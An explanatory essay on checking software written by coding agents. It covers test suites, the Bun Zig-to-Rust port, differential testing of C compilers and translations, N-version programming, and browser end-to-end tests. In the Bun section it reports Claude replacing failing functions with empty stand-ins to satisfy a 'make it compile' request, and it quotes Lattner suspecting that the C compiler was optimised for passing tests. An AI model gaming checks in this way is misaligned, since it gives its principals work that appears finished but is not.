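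Twitter's cases were language-independent, so they worked with a new program written in any programming language. Ordinary tests often call pieces of the program by name, so they stop working when someone rewrites the program in another language. A case that consists only of an input and an expected output still works. Such cases suit coding agents well, because an agent can run the whole suite after each change and see how many cases still fail. The principal can also throw the code away, ask for a new version in another language and judge it by the same cases.

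One good example is JustHTML, an HTML parser, which turns the text of a web page into the tree of headings, paragraphs and links that a browser displays. This is difficult mainly because many web pages contain mistakes, such as `<b><p></b></i>`, which closes `<b>` before the `<p>` inside it and closes an `<i>` that was never opened. The HTML standard specifies what a parser must do with such text, and a public test suite, html5lib-tests, contains thousands of cases with the required results.

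In *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, Emil Stenström reports that his agents' first attempt passed under 1% of the test suite. Over a couple of months of his spare time, they raised that to about 30% and then 100%, but he threw the code away because it was too slow. For the second version, the agents could consult an existing parser called html5ever. It also started below 1% and reached 100%. Along the way, an agent wrote a 690-line component in Rust, which Stenström couldn't read because he doesn't know the language, but it passed the tests.

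He then measured which lines of the program the test suite ran and told the agent to delete the others, reasoning that the tests covered everything important. One part of the parser shrank from 786 lines to 453. The deletions made the program faster and also made the code fit the suite as closely as possible.

Stenström began to worry that he had cut too much, so he had the agent write a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of random and often broken inputs. The fuzzer broke the parser, even though the parser passed every test in the suite at that point. He doesn't say whether the deleted lines would have handled those inputs. After repairs, the parser handled 3 million generated pages without crashing, but this doesn't show that it built the right tree for any of them.

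Stenström did not rely on tests alone either. He reviewed the code as it went in, although he didn't understand all of the algorithms.

The same suite has since been used to test versions in several other languages. In *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, Willison (2025) describes producing a JavaScript version in four and a half hours that passes 9,200 of the tests. OCaml and Swift versions followed within days, according to his *swift-justhtml*. He also quotes a benchmark there in which the Python version took 4,189 milliseconds to parse a set of pages and the JavaScript version took 1,035. Both had passed the suite, which checks whether the output is correct but doesn't measure speed.

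The html5lib-tests suite already existed, and that matters. Breunig (2026), in *All You Need is Specs?*, wrote both the specification and the tests for a new library, whenwords, and published them without any code. The library turns times into phrases such as "3 hours ago". It consists of a description of about 500 lines, a file of 125 test cases and a short prompt for a coding agent to implement five functions in the user's chosen language and keep going until all tests pass. Breunig tried it in Ruby, Python, Rust, Elixir, Swift, PHP and Bash, and Claude succeeded on the first attempt every time.

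In *the spec driven development triangle*, Breunig (2026) recalls that users soon found mistakes in the tests, which by then numbered about 750. Some expected results broke the rounding rule in his own specification, which decides whether something that happened 90 minutes ago happened "1 hour ago" or "2 hours ago". An agent could have passed the faulty tests only by breaking that rule. Users could spot the contradiction because the tests and the specification were both public.

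Breunig also saw that the approach becomes harder to maintain as a library grows. Adding a sentence to the specification to fix a fault in the Elixir version might cause a new fault in the Python version, or only in a Python version written by a different agent. Checking this properly would mean having several agents rebuild the library in every supported language and running all the tests each time. He thinks that is manageable for a small utility but wouldn't build on a database made this way. SQLite, a widely used database, has 51,445 tests by his count.

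Test suites can also measure partial success. Bun aims to run programs written for Node.js, an older and more widely used system, so its developers run a copy of Node's tests. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bun passes 403 of 415 tests for web connections but only 22 of 110 for the inspector, a debugging tool. A single overall percentage would hide this difference, and a principal whose software never uses the inspector might not care about its low score.

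### The Bun port

Bun's own test suite was the main check on the largest of these projects. Bun was originally written in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Its creator, Sumner, was tired of the resulting crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects much of the code that causes such problems. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to rewrite it in Rust.

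Sumner moved the project from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 instances of Claude then worked in parallel, translating the code file by file. At first the translated code didn't run, and it had about 16,000 compiler errors. When Sumner asked for code that compiles, Claude began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which technically met the request, so he had to add a rule against such workarounds.

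After that the agents worked through the test suite. Its tests are in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so they could run unchanged on either version. It had existed before the port, which means that the agents writing the Rust code did not set the expected results. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once everything passed on every platform:

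| Platform | Tests | Individual comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Linux (Debian 13) | 60,624 | 1,386,826 |
| macOS 14 | 58,850 | 1,259,953 |
| Windows 2019 | 57,337 | 1,007,544 |

On Linux, each test makes about 23 comparisons, called assertions. Sumner reports that the team skipped or deleted no tests. The totals for macOS and Windows are smaller, presumably because some tests apply only to certain systems. At public prices, the computing would have cost about $165,000.

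When Sumner wrote his account in July, he knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer worked in the Rust one. His team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently.

One was in Bun's development server, which updates a web page while a programmer edits it. The server has to add a certain file to its list of things to update. The Zig code did this inside an assertion, a check within the program that stops it if a condition is false. This assertion added the file and checked that it was in the expected position. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always runs the code inside the brackets. The port used Rust's `debug_assert!`, which looks equivalent. But when Rust builds the release version that users download, it leaves out every `debug_assert!` and the code inside it. The server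 therefore never added the file, and live updates broke in some projects that used React, a popular library for building web pages.

Debug builds, which developers use while working, kept the line and behaved correctly, so a test on a debug build could not have found the fault. A test on a release build could have, but only with a React page and an edit that triggered this particular update, and the suite evidently had no such test. The loan calculator would have the same fault if the agent added the arrangement fee inside a `debug_assert!`. The lender's tests on a debug build would show 1,211.09, but customers using the release build would see 1,199.10. The lender should therefore test the exact version its customers will use.

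Another regression involved UTF-16, which stores text in two-byte units. Valid UTF-16 text has an even number of bytes, but a damaged or incomplete file may have an odd number. Bun's Zig code divided the number of bytes by two and ignored the remainder, so from five bytes it read two units and dropped the last byte. The Rust function that replaced it stops the whole program when the length is odd, so these files crashed Bun. The fix was to ignore the extra byte again.

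Odd lengths are a well-known boundary case, and a single test with five bytes of text would have caught this, but nobody seems to have written one. The old behaviour may have been a side effect of how the division worked rather than a deliberate decision, and people rarely write tests for behaviour they haven't noticed.

A third regression would have been much harder to trigger with a test. Bun keeps a list of long filenames, and the agents had left in a temporary value that cut the list's capacity from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The smaller limit also exposed an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version would have silently written past the end of its memory, while the Rust version stopped.

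The port was checked by review as well as by tests. When one instance of Claude wrote code, at least two others reviewed it. They saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong. In one case they found code that handed a piece of memory to another component and then released it while that component was still using it. The code had compiled and looked reasonable. Sumner also read a good deal of the Rust next to the original Zig and tried several commands by hand before merging. The 19 regressions got past all of these checks, so the tests alone would probably have missed more, though how many more is unknown.

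Sumner, who supplied the figures, also has a stake in the port's success. He works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. Gergely Orosz, in the engineering newsletter *The Pulse*, was impressed by the port but added that a project like it needs an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. The lender in our example has no such test suite or engineer.

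### Kelley's criticism

The day after Sumner published his account, Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, replied with *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). His main objection is that Sumner wanted to leave Zig because Bun had so many bugs, yet the same test suite had been running on the Zig code all along. "What happened to the test suite being sufficient to catch everything?" Kelley asks. If it missed those bugs, he sees no reason to trust it to check a million lines of code that nobody has reviewed.

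Sumner says the new version fixes 128 bugs that still occur in the last Zig version. The Zig version presumably passed the suite too, so a program with at least 128 bugs can evidently pass it.

Kelley overstates his case when he calls the code unreviewed and says that the test suite was the only argument for shipping it. Sumner also relied on the Claude reviewers and on his own reading, though no person had read all of the code. The suite only had to show whether the Rust version still did what the Zig version did, not find every bug in Bun. Many of the old bugs were memory errors that appear only when events happen in an unusual order, which tests with fixed inputs rarely trigger. A suite that misses those errors can still be good at detecting when a function starts returning the wrong answer. The port relied on Rust's compiler to catch the memory errors, which it can do without anyone having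 to think of the right input. However, the compiler checks less in blocks marked "unsafe", which contain about 4% of the new code.

Kelley also disputes Sumner's claim that his team was already fuzzing the Zig code around the clock as a precaution. Kelley says the Bun team told him in calls that they weren't fuzzing anything. Both accounts could be true if the fuzzing started after those calls, but neither gives dates.

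Kelley is no more neutral than Sumner. Bun used to donate $60,000 a year to the foundation behind Zig, and the payments stopped after Anthropic bought Bun. Much of Kelley's post is a personal attack on Sumner, but his question about the test suite doesn't depend on the attack or the lost donations.

Other people's experience with the Rust version of Bun has been mixed. Prisma, a company that hosts databases and applications, had run into memory leaks and stuck database connections with the Zig version. It tried the same situations on the Rust version, and an engineer there said the new version handled them perfectly. These tests were fully external because Prisma chose them from its own failures. But Prisma later launched a product on the Rust version, so it also had reasons to like the result.

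The stable release came out on 20 August 2026. The next one, version 1.4.1, fixed 202 issues, and its notes describe at least 14 of them as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, deleting a folder along with its contents failed with an error, and a standard way of comparing two objects gave the wrong result. The notes don't show how many regressions came from the port and how many from the many new features in the same release. Users found that ordinary operations had stopped working even though the program had more than 60,000 tests. When developers fix such a fault, they can add the input that revealed it to the test suite, with the correct result, so that the next version has to pass that test too.

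## Comparing outputs with a reference system

In a differential comparison, the reference system supplies the expected results, so nobody has to work them out beforehand. If the lender uses the branch calculator as the reference, checking ten thousand loans takes hardly more work than checking ten.

The classic account of the method is *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998), which draws on McKeeman's experience at Digital Equipment Corporation with C compilers, programs that translate source code into instructions a computer can run. McKeeman wanted computers to judge results instead of people. He also thought the method would be useful when replacing old software, because existing customers rely on what the old version does. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) reports that Google's engineers also use the method, running two versions of a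 system on the same input.

### From random loans to a short list

The tester first writes a generator, a small program that makes up inputs. If it types random characters into the form, both calculators will show an error message nearly every time, leaving the arithmetic untested. McKeeman's team generated inputs at seven levels, from random characters to complete C programs that resembled real ones. The lower levels were still useful, since one compiler failed on a number with too many leading zeros, but only the higher levels reached the later stages of a compiler. The lender's generator would therefore produce mostly plausible loans, with some negative terms and misplaced commas mixed in.

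Settings are inputs too, and testers easily forget them. When McKeeman first ran tests with randomly chosen compiler options, the first test revealed a compiler that couldn't compile its own header files.

A language model can write the generator. *DIFUZZI* (2026), a tool that measures how similarly two programs behave, gives a model the reference program and some example inputs. It then tries out the generator and treats an input as valid if the reference program finishes normally within a time limit. This rule steers the generator away from inputs that crash the reference. If the branch calculator crashes at zero interest, the comparison may never include an interest-free loan.

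After running both programs, the tester has to normalise the outputs, which means removing differences that don't matter. One calculator might print a currency sign, list a repayment schedule in reverse order or put the current time at the top of the page. A script can strip the sign, sort the rows and delete the time. For scientific programs, *Kaizen* (2026) applies a configurable tolerance to numerical results.

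*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) gives examples of both too little and too much normalisation. Hassnain re-tested the published output of eleven research systems that use language models to translate C programs into Rust, with the original C as the reference. One system, RustMap, compared complete logs, which differed for every one of its small example programs, so the comparison couldn't separate good translations from bad. After ignoring differences in spacing, capital letters and numerical precision, Hassnain found 13 programs that gave wrong results, including one that read the Roman numeral MCmxC as 1000.

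RustMap also translated bzip2, a program that compresses files. The translation passed RustMap's check, even though every compressed file it produced began with 5,000 zero bytes and the ordinary bzip2 program refuses to open such a file. The check missed this fault because it normalised each file with a repair tool before unpacking it. Whoever writes a normalisation rule decides that some difference doesn't matter, so the lender should get to see the list of rules.

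The next step is to shrink each failing input. Suppose the calculators disagree on a loan of 183,411.07 at 5.913% over 287 months. A script changes the term to one month, then the amount to 100,000, and keeps both changes because the calculators still disagree after each one. When it changes the rate to 6%, or to 5.91%, the disagreement disappears, so the script restores 5.913%. The loan is now simple enough to check by hand. The branch calculator shows 100,492.75 and the new one shows 100,492.50. The missing 25 cents is one month's interest on 100,000 at 0.003%, so the new calculator must be dropping the third decimal of the rate.

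McKeeman's team shrank C programs in the same way, using 23 kinds of change, such as deleting a statement or replacing a constant with 1. This typically reduced a program of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, and often took 10,000 or more runs of the compiler. Shrinking also makes it easier to spot failures caused by the same bug, which random tests keep triggering until someone fixes it.

When the outputs differ, someone has to decide which program is wrong. In McKeeman's tests, most of the bugs were in the compilers he used for comparison. A third program can help if its output matches one of the other two, but the majority can also be wrong. Sometimes neither program is wrong, because the request allows both outputs.

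### Two cents on a one-year loan

Suppose the lender's page also shows the last payment, which differs slightly from the others because it corrects for the rounding in them. For a loan of 200,000 at 6% over 12 months, both calculators show a monthly payment of 17,213.29, but the branch calculator shows a last payment of 17,213.22 and the new one shows 17,213.24.

The branch calculator rounds the interest to the nearest cent every month. After the first payment the customer owes 183,786.71, and a month's interest on that is 918.93355. The branch calculator adds 918.93, while the new calculator keeps the fraction of a cent and rounds only the final figure. Over the year these fractions add up to two cents. On a thirty-year loan the gap could in theory reach about 5.00, because an early rounding error accrues interest for decades.

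Neither calculator has a bug. The formula in the lender's request determines the regular payment, but not whether the balance is rounded to whole cents between payments. That depends on the lender's contracts and accounts, which the agent may never have seen. Copying the old rounding would remove the difference, but the lender should make that choice. Many of the ten thousand loans will probably differ by a few cents for the same reason, and until the lender decides, these differences will make any real faults hard to find.

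If the lender prefers the new calculator's method, the script can check whether monthly rounding explains each difference. For each loan that differs, it can recalculate the schedule with and without monthly rounding. If the schedule with monthly rounding gives the branch calculator's figure to the cent, and the one without it gives the new calculator's figure, monthly rounding explains the difference. If either figure doesn't match, someone should look at the loan. This is safer than ignoring differences of up to two cents on one-year loans, which would also accept a last payment of 17,213.23, the figure the new calculator would show if it cut off the extra decimals instead of rounding.

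### C programs with only one meaning

The C language leaves the results of many programs undefined. For example, if a program adds 1 to the largest value an `int` can hold, a compiler may do anything with it. Two correct compilers can therefore produce different results from the same program, so comparing their outputs on such programs would raise many false alarms.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, solved this with Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one permitted meaning. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, where anything may happen, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose from several options. Csmith's programs must avoid all undefined behaviour, and their output must not depend on which options the compiler chooses for unspecified behaviour.

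Csmith builds a program piece by piece, picking each piece at random from what the language's grammar allows at that point and checking it before keeping it. It gives variables a value when it creates them. It also tracks which variables each piece reads and changes, and discards a piece if the result could depend on the order in which the compiler evaluates its parts. Some problems appear only when the program runs, so Csmith wraps arithmetic in small functions that guard against overflow, and keeps positions in a list within the list's bounds.

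The program prints a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of its variables. All correct compilers for the same type of machine should produce a program that prints the same number. About a tenth of the programs never finish, so the tester sets a time limit.

Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs in C compilers over three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a free compiler widely used on Linux, translated a comparison so that 1 counted as greater than 255.

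Csmith cannot compute the correct checksum for a program it generates, so testing with it requires a second compiler, or a second setting of the same one, for comparison. A later generator, YARPGen, can compute the expected result itself. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) explains that the programs YARPGen generates contain no loops, so it can track the exact value of every variable as it writes the code. When an addition would overflow, for instance, it writes a subtraction instead.

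Livinskii and colleagues still compared compilers with each other, because this makes test programs easier to shrink. If a test program contains its own expected answer, the shrinking tool has to update that answer whenever a deletion changes the correct one. With a second compiler, the tool can delete any code as long as the program stays valid, then compare the outputs again.

### Claude's C compiler

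By early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had used 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler in Rust without internet access. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. Carlini describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the feedback the agents received. He reasoned that Claude would solve whatever problem the tests defined, so a flawed test would lead it to solve the wrong one. While the agents worked on existing test suites, the work was easy to divide because each agent could pick a different failing test. They reached a pass rate of 99% this way.

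The agents then tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and got stuck. The kernel consists of many files, but a tester can only see whether the whole kernel works. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as the reference:

1. A script picked most of the kernel's files at random and compiled them with GCC.
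2. It compiled the remaining files with Claude's compiler and combined everything into one kernel.
3. If that kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled.
4. If the kernel failed, the script compiled some of those files with GCC instead and tried again, to narrow down where the bug was.

If one of 64 files causes the failure and the script halves the set each time, it finds that file in six rounds. Because each agent started from a different random set, the agents could work on different bugs at once. Some files worked separately but failed together, so Carlini also had to search for such pairs.

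Unlike the reference in the loan example, GCC supplied parts of the kernel that Carlini could assume were good. The test only checked whether the kernel worked, so it could miss a mistake in a part it never used. Nobody compared the two compilers' output directly, which would have been pointless because two correct compilers can produce quite different machine instructions.

The finished compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It also compiles the database SQLite and the game Doom, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests.

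But a pass rate of 99% doesn't show that Claude's compiler still depends on GCC in places and produces slow programs. On ordinary PC processors, the Linux kernel starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this must fit in 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced over 60, so it calls GCC for this part. Claude's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a program that can run, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler's output is less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations off.

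Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM family of compiler tools, reviewed the compiler's code and thought it resembled a competent textbook compiler. But he also said that several design choices "suggest optimization toward passing tests" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). That raises the question of how well the compiler would handle programs its developers hadn't tested it with.

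### Regehr's test

Someone had already tried Csmith and YARPGen on the compiler and posted the results online. They made John Regehr curious, since his research group had produced both tools. Regehr (2026) describes what happened when he continued the testing:

| Test of Claude's compiler | Result |
|---|---|
| Most existing test suites | about 99% passed |
| Csmith, original version | 14 of 101 programs miscompiled |
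| YARPGen, original version | 5 of 101 programs miscompiled |
| YARPGen, after 11 fixes | none of about 200,000 miscompiled |
| Csmith, after the same 11 fixes | none of about 200,000 miscompiled |

A compiler with a 99% pass rate thus got about 14% of Csmith's programs wrong. The two figures are compatible because the agents had worked against test suites and fixed most of the bugs those suites could reveal. Csmith's programs were new to the agents and combined features in ways that people rarely do.

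A random program also has many more chances to go wrong than a short test of one feature. In a hypothetical example, if a compiler mistranslates one operation in 7,000, a program with 1,000 operations will contain a mistake about 13% of the time. The 99% is therefore a poor guide to how often the compiler will translate a large program correctly.

Regehr ran YARPGen in a loop and shortened each program that the compiler compiled incorrectly. One of the shortened programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3 and prints the answer, which should be 1,119,164,001. The first number fits into a 32-bit variable only if the variable is "unsigned", which means it can't hold negative numbers. Several of the faults came from mixing up signed and unsigned numbers.

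Regehr gave the shrunken programs to OpenAI's Codex, which also had GCC and LLVM to compare with, and asked it, without further guidance, to fix each bug and add a test. Codex went badly wrong once, when the shrinking had gone too far and produced a program with undefined behaviour. He discarded that attempt because the program had no correct output for the compiler to match.

Regehr doesn't program in Rust and didn't try to understand the compiler's code, so he is in much the same position as the lender. He says the fixes seem to work, but he doesn't know whether they are good in any other sense. He did learn from the experiment that the compiler wasn't so specialised for its original tests that it could never handle C in general, because eleven fixes would not have corrected that.

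He was still not very impressed. The bugs were mostly the kind people make when they haven't read the C standard carefully, and he doesn't think his group ever found a bug like that in GCC. He expects more such bugs in the parts of C that neither tool covers.

### The LibJS port

A reference can also check a program's intermediate results. Ladybird, a web browser under development, has a component called LibJS that runs JavaScript in web pages. Kling (2026), who leads the project, described moving part of LibJS from C++ to Rust with Claude Code and Codex. He directed the agents with hundreds of small prompts, and the port took about two weeks and came to about 25,000 lines.

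This part of LibJS turns JavaScript into a syntax tree, which represents the structure of the code, and then into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that the rest of LibJS carries out. Kling required the new version's output to match the old version's byte for byte. According to Ladybird (2026), the bytecode was identical across 52,898 tests from test262, the public test suite for JavaScript, and 12,461 of the project's own tests. Kling reports that the syntax trees matched too.

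Comparing the trees and bytecode exactly is much stricter than checking whether a JavaScript program prints the right answer. Wrong bytecode can give the right answer for some values and fail for others, and an exact comparison catches the error even when the answer is right. It also shows which stage is at fault, because if the trees match but the bytecode doesn't, the error must have been introduced between the tree and the bytecode. Willison thinks a trusted version to compare with makes this kind of work with agents much less risky.

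The drawback is that the new version has to copy the old one's design, including its bugs. This method suits a port, where the aim is to change only the programming language. It would be a poor way to test the lender's calculator, since the agent's code may store figures differently from the branch calculator and still get every payment right.

### Inputs that nobody compared

A comparison can easily miss the inputs that expose a defect, as Hassnain's study shows. All eleven translation systems he studied had published faulty translations, and he found 160 defects. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of those cases, the check as published had never compared the original program and its translation on an input that would expose the defect.

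One system had translated Zopfli, another compression program. Its developers reported that the translation had passed a million random inputs of between 10 and 10 million characters, so none was empty. Given an empty file, the original writes a short but valid compressed file, and the translation writes nothing. The random tests missed this case, which a tester with a list of boundaries would probably have tried first.

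In another system, VERT, the comparison sometimes did not take place. One of its translated functions calculates hexagonal numbers but returns 9 instead of 15 for the input 3. The function is listed in VERT's records as having passed both a random test and a formal check. But Hassnain found that the formal check, as published, stopped before reaching the line that compares the two results. A tester can guard against this by putting a deliberate error into the new program and checking that the comparison reports it.

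Even a good generator eventually stops finding bugs, though some may remain. Livinskii and colleagues note that other methods kept finding many bugs in GCC and LLVM after Csmith had apparently stopped finding them. Each generator tends to produce certain kinds of programs, which leave some parts of a compiler untested. According to their papers, neither Csmith nor YARPGen generates programs that use floating-point numbers, the usual way for a computer to handle decimals. So the 400,000 clean runs put an upper limit on how often the repaired compiler fails on programs like the generated ones, but they are no evidence about a loan calculator that works with decimals.

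### When the reference is wrong or missing

Comparing outputs with an old system treats that system's mistakes as correct, just as testing against expected values saved from it does. In 12 of Hassnain's 160 defects, the Rust program matched a bug fix or a recorded expected answer, and the C program did not. He counted these as defects because the translation systems were claimed to preserve the C program's behavior, though a principal might well prefer the Rust program's behavior in these cases.

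A new feature has no reference. The branch calculator doesn't account for the 1% arrangement fee, so it can't directly give an expected payment for a loan that includes one. The lender can still use it to check that the two calculators agree when the fee is set to zero. If they no longer agree, adding the fee has broken something else. The tester can also enter 200,000 with the fee into the new calculator and 202,000 into the branch calculator. Both should show 1,199.10 × 1.01, or 1,211.09.

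The second comparison works only if the tester understands the fee. A tester who misreads it the same way the agent did will instead add 5.56 to the branch calculator's payment, and the incorrect program will pass.

### Two programs with the same fault

A comparison also misses any fault that both programs share. A lender without an old calculator might ask a second agent to write one from the same request, then compare the two programs' outputs. This works well if the programs make their mistakes independently. Engineers once hoped to build very reliable systems on that assumption by running several versions of a program and using the majority output.

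Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

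The programs were good. Six never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of the cases. What mattered was how often several failed on the same case. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chances that none fails, that exactly one fails and that more than one fails are:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ · [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

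P(more than one) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

If the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson measured, more than one program would have failed in about 126 of a million cases. They observed 1,255 such cases, which is 100.51 standard deviations above the expected number. A difference of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. In two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

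Some of the shared faults were simple mistakes in geometry. One way to check whether three points lie on a straight line is to measure the angle at one of them. If that point is at one end, the angle is 0 degrees, and if it is between the other two, the angle is 180. More than one student forgot the second case. Each result was either true or false, so two programs that got the same result wrong gave the same wrong answer, and comparing them would not have revealed the mistake.

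The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using the same specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When those 48 programs were run on a million more cases, two or more failed on the same case 429 times, against about 115 expected. Using a different agent or programming language often didn't prevent shared failures. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

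Most of the overlap came from one mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, the circle through them can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

A majority vote still helped. On average, single programs failed 387 times and groups of three failed 131 times. More than half of the single-program average comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, which two better programs can easily outvote. Voting didn't help when two of the three programs had the circle mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

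Unrelated compilers seem less likely to make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated C compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They guess that most compiler bugs are in internal stages that each team designs differently. This may not carry over to compilers written by AI models, because the models have learned from many of the same existing compilers.

A second agent's calculator is worth having if the lender has no better reference. It will probably expose a slip such as a dropped decimal, because another agent is unlikely to make the same one. But if both agents misread the sentence about the fee in the same way, both calculators will show 1,204.66 and agree on every other loan.

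## End-to-end tests in a browser

The lender's customers type into a form and read the monthly payment off the screen, where it can be wrong even if the payment formula is right. For example, a customer may type the amount as "200,000". If the page uses JavaScript's `parseFloat`, a common way to turn text into a number, it will stop reading at the comma, treat the amount as 200, and show a monthly payment of 1.20. An end-to-end browser test that types the comma can detect this error, which a test that passes the number 200000 directly to the calculating code would miss.

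### One run of the loan page

First, a script starts the application with known data, which here means an empty database. A tool such as Playwright or Selenium then opens a real browser and controls it from a program. Leaving out the arrangement fee again, a Playwright test of the loan page could look like this, with comments after each `#`:

```
from playwright.sync_api import expect

def test_saved_quote_survives_reload(page):
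    page.goto("http://localhost:8000")            # open the loan page

    page.get_by_label("Amount").fill("200000")    # find each box by its label
    page.get_by_label("Annual rate").fill("6")
    page.get_by_label("Months").fill("360")
    page.get_by_role("button", name="Calculate").click()

    # wait for the payment to appear, then check it
    expect(page.get_by_label("Monthly payment")).to_contain_text("1,199.10")

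    page.get_by_role("button", name="Save quote").click()
    expect(page.get_by_text("Quote saved")).to_be_visible()

    page.reload()                                 # start the page afresh
    quotes = page.get_by_role("list", name="Saved quotes").get_by_role("listitem")
    expect(quotes).to_have_count(1)               # exactly one saved quote
    expect(quotes).to_contain_text("1,199.10")
```

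The script finds each element by its visible label or its role, such as "button" or "list", so the tester doesn't need to know how the agent built the page. But the lender has to specify the labels in its request. Otherwise, an agent may reasonably label the first box "Principal", and the test will fail on a page that works.

The lines that begin with `expect` contain the oracles. Each line repeats its check until it succeeds or reaches a time limit, which is normally five seconds. The payment check looks for 1,199.10 anywhere in the element, because the page also shows a currency sign. It would therefore accept 11,199.10. The tester can require the complete text instead, but then the request has to specify the currency sign.

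The test reloads the page because the agent's code can display "Quote saved" after someone presses the button even if it saved nothing. The quote may even appear in the list, since the page can hold a copy in memory. Reloading clears that memory, so the page has to fetch the quote from wherever the program stores it.

A quote that survives a reload may still be in the wrong place:

| Where the program keeps the quote | After a reload | In a new browser session | After a server restart, in the same browser |
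|---|---|---|---|
| The page's memory | gone | gone | gone |
| The browser's own storage | still there | gone | still there |
| The server's memory | still there | still there | gone |
| The database | still there | still there | still there |

If the program saves a quote only in the browser, a customer who saves one on a phone won't find it on a laptop. A test can catch this by signing in as the same customer from a second, empty browser session. Restarting the server and looking for the quote again catches quotes that exist only in the server's memory.

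Starting with an empty database matters just as much. If yesterday's run left one quote of 1,199.10 behind, a program that saves nothing will still show exactly one quote after the reload and pass the test, while a correct program will show two and fail.

After checking the page, the tester should check the stored record, because other systems may use it. The page might show the right payment even though the program stores the rate as 0.06 and the accounts department's software needs 6. The lender may not know the table names the agent chose, which are needed to check the database directly. It is easier to ask for a spreadsheet export of the quotes and have the test check the row.

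Browser tests are slow because each one has to load pages and wait for the server. The lender can check the arithmetic with its fixed-value tests and use a few dozen browser tests for what customers do on the page.

### Tests that fail at random

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same program. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) studied how developers had fixed such tests in 51 open-source projects and identified the cause in 161 cases. In 74 of them, the test hadn't waited properly for something to finish.

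One of those tests started a server, paused for two seconds and then checked that the server was online. It failed whenever the server took longer. The developers replaced the pause with a wait that ended as soon as the server responded, and limited the whole test to 180 seconds. A long limit adds little time, because the test normally continues well before reaching it. A fixed delay always runs in full, so people tend to keep it short. In the fixes that Luo and colleagues examined, fixed delays averaged 1.52 seconds and limits on waiting for a condition averaged 13.04 seconds.

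Few of those projects had tests that operate a user interface. *An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests* (Romano, Song and colleagues, 2021) looked at 235 flaky tests of this kind, 152 for the web and the rest for Android. Timing was the problem in 79 of the web tests. One test waited until a button was on the screen and then clicked it, but sometimes the shaded background of a dialog box still covered the button. Another created a label, then looked for it in a list before the server had finished storing it.

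In 13 of the web tests, the problem was how the test found an element. Many tests use a selector, which is an address in the page's structure, such as "the third box in the second section". If the agent later adds a box for the arrangement fee, the third box may be a different one, and the script will type the number of months into the wrong place. The page still works, so the failed test is a false alarm. Finding elements by their labels is less fragile because the agent can rearrange the page without changing the labels.

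Tests can also interfere with each other through shared data. If one test saves a quote and another expects an empty list, the second test's result depends on which runs first. Of the 19 order-dependent tests in the study by Luo and colleagues, developers fixed 14 by setting up or clearing the shared data around each test. A test's result can also depend on the date. Romano and colleagues describe a calendar test that failed only on the first two days of a month.

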